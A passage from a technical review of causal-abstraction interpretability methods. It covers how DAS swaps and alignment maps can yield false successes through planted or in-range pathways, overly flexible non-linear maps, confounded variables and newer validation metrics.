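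Restricted DAS is a more demanding test because it can't use the most obvious directions. When Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the one DAS had learned, restricted DAS succeeded in 24 to 33 per cent of cases in Pythia-6.9B. None of the 2,232 successes was suspect. This suggests that the genuine signal extends beyond a few directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued in their reply to Makelov and colleagues.

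Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result for subject–verb agreement. About 30 per cent of successes were suspect, both with one direction of natural variation excluded (49 of 154) and with four excluded (47 of 155). On the gender task, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All the suspect successes came from interventions at the last token after layer 20, where whole-state swaps produced no suspect successes and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808. The suspect successes involved neurons that are active on natural prompts but were outside their normal range.

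The 30 per cent is a share of rare successes, since restricted DAS changed only 6 per cent of the answers in this task. Each site had only three random seeds, so the 49 cases come from at most three training runs. The two settings gave almost the same numbers and may have produced similar directions, in which case they don't independently confirm the result. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates. Without a planted pathway to switch off, they can't confirm that the mechanism is false, and clamping may itself change how later layers behave.

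The near absence of suspect cases elsewhere is harder to interpret. In models with visible planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes, so it would probably have revealed widespread use of such pathways. For in-range pathways it caught at most 2.6 per cent, and in Pythia-6.9B at most 0.3 per cent. We would therefore expect about zero suspect cases among the 2,232 successes even if many of them had used in-range pathways.

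The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and in the two largest models it covers only every other later layer. It would miss a pathway through attention. This is a serious gap because Tanyel and Ayvaz traced much of the excess effect of learned swaps to attention.

### From planted pathways to ordinary ones

A planted pathway can show that a detector fails, because the experimenter knows the right answer for each intervention. The low scores for distance at the site are convincing evidence of such a failure. Planting can also show that DAS will use a shortcut when one is available, but not how often ordinary networks contain such shortcuts or how strong they are. Liu and Chen chose the number of units and calibrated most families so that exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation would move the logit difference by about 3. If the pathways were weaker or less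 accessible, far fewer of DAS's successes might depend on them.

"Silent" also has a narrow meaning here. The planted units stay at zero on sentences built from a few templates, but Liu and Chen did not require them to stay at zero on other text. Similarly, the values of the suspect neurons in Qwen2.5-7B may fall outside the range seen on sentences about keys and cabinets but be normal in other contexts. Liu and Chen acknowledge that natural prompts from outside the benchmark would be a stricter reference.

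There is some evidence that false successes arise without planting. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports them in networks trained on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using learned linear maps slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. Such a map can connect two directions that the network does not normally link, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output. The intervention then appears to control a variable that the network never used in that way.

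## Untrained networks that pass the test: how much freedom an alignment may have

A swap can also falsely succeed in a network nobody has tampered with if the experimenter has too much freedom in choosing what to swap. An alignment map specifies which part of a network's state stands for which variable of the high-level model. Most of the experiments so far used simple maps, which picked out a whole state, some of its neurons or, after a rotation, some of its directions. More generally, the map can be any function φ that turns the state into new coordinates and has an inverse, φ⁻¹, that turns them back. The swap works as it does with a rotation, but uses φ instead.

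Rotations are linear, meaning each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test becomes uninformative if φ can be arbitrarily complicated.

### A map that looks up the answer

According to their theorem, if a network solves a task, then any algorithm that solves the same task can pass the swap test perfectly on that network, given a suitable map. The proof needs four further assumptions:

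- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- At every layer, different inputs give different states.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads the network to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, and every layer has a coordinate to spare.

The second assumption resembles a result Nikolaou and colleagues proved for the last token's state. Sutter and colleagues proved a version of it for whole layers of untrained transformers. The third assumption can fail in theory, because some models may be unable to rank certain tokens first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

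The proof amounts to building a lookup table. Suppose the earlier network that adds three numbers picks its answer from a list of whole numbers. The high-level model first computes S1, the sum of the first two input numbers.

1. Number the inputs, so that [1, 3, 5] is input 1 and [4, 5, 6] is input 2. Choose φ so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. With two coordinates, the two states become (1, 1) and (2, 2).
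2. Let the first coordinate stand for S1. Swapping it from input 2 into input 1 gives (2, 1), which no input produces. This combination identifies both inputs, so it determines the counterfactual target, 9 + 5 = 14.
3. Choose φ⁻¹ so that it turns (2, 1) into a state from which the network answers 14. Such states lie all around the state for [4, 5, 5], because a small enough change to that state leaves the answer the same.

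Every other combination gets its own state in the same way. There are always enough states, since even a tiny region contains more points than any list of combinations could use.

This result doesn't depend on how the network actually adds. An algorithm that instead starts by adding the last two numbers predicts 1 + 11 = 12 for the same swap, and it also passes if φ⁻¹ turns (2, 1) into a state that gives 12. The network's state only has to carry the input. The map uses that information to supply a new state, which the later layers turn into an answer.

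### Networks that had learned nothing

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, so the network gives its own answer, right or wrong. But a swap between two different inputs usually creates a new combination, and we can choose which state the map assigns to it. A map could therefore produce the right answers after swaps even in a network that can't do the task.

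Sutter and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a small three-layer network receives four short vectors and decides whether both pairs match or neither does, like the earlier task with pairs of shapes. In the other, Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters have to find the name that isn't repeated, and the proposed variable is whether the repeated name came first or second. The linear maps were rotations learned with DAS. The non-linear maps were small invertible neural networks with up to ten layers, trained with the same loss. The table gives the IIA on examples not used for training.

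| Network | Solves the task | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| pairs, trained | yes | much lower in layer 3 than before it | near the maximum in every layer |
| pairs, random weights | no | lower than with the non-linear map | over 80% (best of five runs) |
| Pythia-410M, trained | yes | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| Pythia-410M, random weights | no | well short of 100% | about 100% |
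| Pythia-31M and 70M, trained | no | not given | lower than with random weights |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent on the first task. With linear maps, a researcher would conclude that the trained network holds the pairs' results in its early layers and has largely lost them by the third layer. With non-linear maps, that difference between layers disappears.

More troublingly, Pythia models with random weights reached a perfect score at every size. The small trained models did worse than their untrained versions, possibly because training had left their states pointing in similar directions, which would make the input harder for the map to extract. If so, the score reflects how accessible the input is and is only weak evidence about whether the model does the task.

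The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it. A third algorithm for the pairs task copies the first vector and then computes the answer in one step. It scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map, although further tests suggested that the states did carry the vector. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

### A value that the output never reads

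Even a small map can make an unused value look used. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit with four input bits and two internal values, D1 and D2. D1 is 1 if the first pair of bits matches. D2 is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, which is already the final answer. The output copies D2, so the circuit carries D1 without using it.

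The high-level model has a variable for each pair, B1 and B2, and compares them to get the answer. An invertible map connects the two:

B1 = D1

B2 = 1 if D1 and D2 are equal, and 0 otherwise

Suppose only the first pair matches in the base, and it does not match in the source. Transferring B1 should leave the base with no matching pairs, so the answer should change from 0 to 1.

| | D1 | D2 | Output |
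|---|---|---|---|
| base | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| after copying D1 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| after swapping B1 through the map | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Copying D1 has no effect, as we would expect of an unused value, but swapping B1 through the map gives the predicted answer. In the new coordinates the base is (B1, B2) = (1, 0), and the swap changes it to (0, 0). To keep B2 at 0 when B1 changes, the map has to set D2 to 1, and the output depends on D2.

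Geiger and colleagues use this example to show that we can divide the same system into variables in more than one way. The high-level model correctly predicts the result of every intervention defined through the map, but the successful swap does not show that the output depends on D1. To test whether a particular stored value is used, a researcher needs a map that does not also change other stored values.

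### Allowing only linear maps

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can't reproduce the trick with B2, because no weighted sum of two bits records whether they are equal. In Pythia-410M, the linear map's IIA rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored near 100 per cent from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally. Even the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so the map may have done part of the task itself.

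Linear maps can also miss information that a network certainly uses. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single state at each step. When the repetition begins, that state is the only link between the input and the output, so the network must use the tokens stored in it.

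The smallest networks stored each token at a different scale, much as the number 0.352 holds the digits 3, 5 and 2. Adding 0.03 changes the middle digit to 8, but a swap replaces all three digits together because a single number has only one direction. The networks' states contain more than one number, but they have the same problem because every direction mixes tokens from several positions.

Csordás and colleagues tested linear swaps with a version of DAS that also learned how many directions to give each position. They then tried an edit based on scale. It subtracts a learned vector for the old token and adds one for the new token, after multiplying both by a factor that depends on the position. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five networks of each size.

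| Numbers in the state | Repeating the sequence | Linear swap, single tokens | Linear swap, neighbouring pairs | Edit based on scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

A researcher limited to linear swaps would have found nothing in the two smallest networks, even though those networks repeated nearly every sequence correctly. The search method doesn't seem to be the cause, because it succeeded on equally small networks that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence.

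The edit based on scale is non-linear but has a narrow form, so unlike an unrestricted map, it could easily have failed. Csordás and colleagues arrived at it after looking inside the networks and finding that the gates that admit new input closed gradually over the sequence. The edit's success does not identify a unique code, however, because it also worked in the largest networks, where linear swaps showed that each position had its own directions.

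### New inputs and the size of the map

Sutter and colleagues point out that the map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting. It lists a state for every combination of inputs, so building it requires knowing the right answer for each combination beforehand. A learned map that also works on new inputs must capture something more general.

It is less clear how new the test inputs have to be. The scores for untrained networks already came from examples that the maps had not seen in training. In a further experiment on finding the other name, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, and IIA was low. RAVEL's split by entity applies the same kind of test to cities and verbs. A failure on new names doesn't show that the variable is unused, because a flexible map may have had too few names to learn from. Success is more informative, especially if the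 same procedure fails on an untrained copy of the network.

Another option is to penalize complex maps. Pythia-410M began to do the task at about training step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only as training advanced, but with the eight-layer map, IIA hardly differed between the trained and untrained models. It therefore helps to report the smallest map that reaches a given score and compare it with the smallest that reaches the same score in an untrained copy.

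But nobody has a principled rule for how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, a problem that Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If the map is too simple, it can miss variables that the network uses. Allowing more complex maps can lead researchers to find variables that the network doesn't use, and the scores alone don't show how much complexity to allow. Researchers had the same dispute about probes and proposed control tasks, measures of description length and explicit trade-offs between accuracy and complexity, but they never settled on one.

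Philosophers faced a similar problem much earlier. Some proposed that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes its states to the computation's states and preserves the steps between them. Critics replied that such mappings are far too easy to find. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts to have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. Geiger and colleagues make this requirement precise with causal abstraction, but they recognise that causal abstraction leaves open which mappings to allow. They argue that it is best to explore this question in connection with generalisation and prediction. By that standard, the lookup table is a poor explanation, because we can't learn anything about the network from it that its author did not already put into it.

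### Two variables that always agree

Even the simplest map can pass the test with the wrong variable if the test inputs don't distinguish it from the right one. Suppose a network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂. A hidden unit copies x₁, the output copies the hidden unit, and the network ignores x₂. A researcher proposes that the hidden unit copies x₂ instead, and tests this only on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

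| Base | Source | Hidden unit after the swap | Output predicted by the wrong account | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The wrong account and the right one both have an IIA of 100 per cent. They disagree on the input (1, 0), for which the wrong account predicts 0 and the network gives 1. Restricting the map to linear functions would not rule out the wrong account, because this map only reads off single values and so is already linear. A fresh sample of inputs would not rule it out either if the two bits agree in all of them.

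One possible response is to restrict the account to inputs where x₁ = x₂, much as the clique method in BERT found accounts that hold on part of the data. The account's predictions are then correct, but it is still wrong about the cause. The output follows x₁ even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so changing x₂ would not change it.

No finite set of tests removes this problem completely, because a network could match the proposed account on every tested input and depart from it on the next. Researchers have to think of variables that could be confused with the proposed one and test inputs on which the two differ. For the relation between two nouns in BERT, for example, this meant checking whether the vector held the nouns themselves.

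### Metrics and certificates from 2026

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten simulated systems with accepted explanations, including a gas, a logic circuit and a computer processor. It also tested versions in which the explanation had been made wrong on purpose. In six further experiments, each designed around a subtle error, IIA detected only two of the errors.

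They propose a different score, the causal abstraction error, which detected all six. It compares the network and the high-level model under interventions on several variables at once. It also changes parts of the network that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and counts any effect on the result as an error. This should expose the mistake about x₁ and x₂, because the wrong account leaves x₁ out. The test would therefore change x₁ by itself, and the output would change.

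That advantage comes from trying combinations that the original inputs never produce. In a language model, random changes to the unmapped parts of a state could also activate a hidden pathway and make a correct explanation look wrong. Méloux and colleagues saw a mild form of this in one experiment, where the extra test raised the valid explanation's error and made the invalid one harder to identify.

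Rare errors also take more interventions to find. If an explanation is wrong in a fraction p of cases, the number of interventions needed to detect an error is proportional to 1/p. An error that occurs in one case in a thousand therefore takes about a hundred times as many interventions to detect as one that occurs in one case in ten.

The new score doesn't solve the problem of overly flexible maps. The researcher supplies the map along with the explanation, and Méloux and colleagues say that a sufficiently complicated map could still be made to pass. They require each variable to have a separate part of the system, which rules out some such maps but not all.

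Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with uncertainty in the scores. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and the method then gives a confidence interval for the average score over them. If the number of swaps n is fixed in advance, the simplest version guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ when

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

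A researcher would need 738 swaps to estimate an IIA to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Other versions of this calculation remain valid when the researcher checks the results along the way or concentrates on swaps that seem likely to fail.

This guards against reading too much into a small sample, but the method takes the alignment map as given. An untrained Pythia model with a perfect IIA could therefore receive a certificate, and so could the wrong account of x₁ and x₂. The certificate would still be correct, because it covers only the average score for the stated map, inputs and interventions. Because these must be stated, a reader can at least check whether the test used the same names as the training data, or whether two variables never differed.
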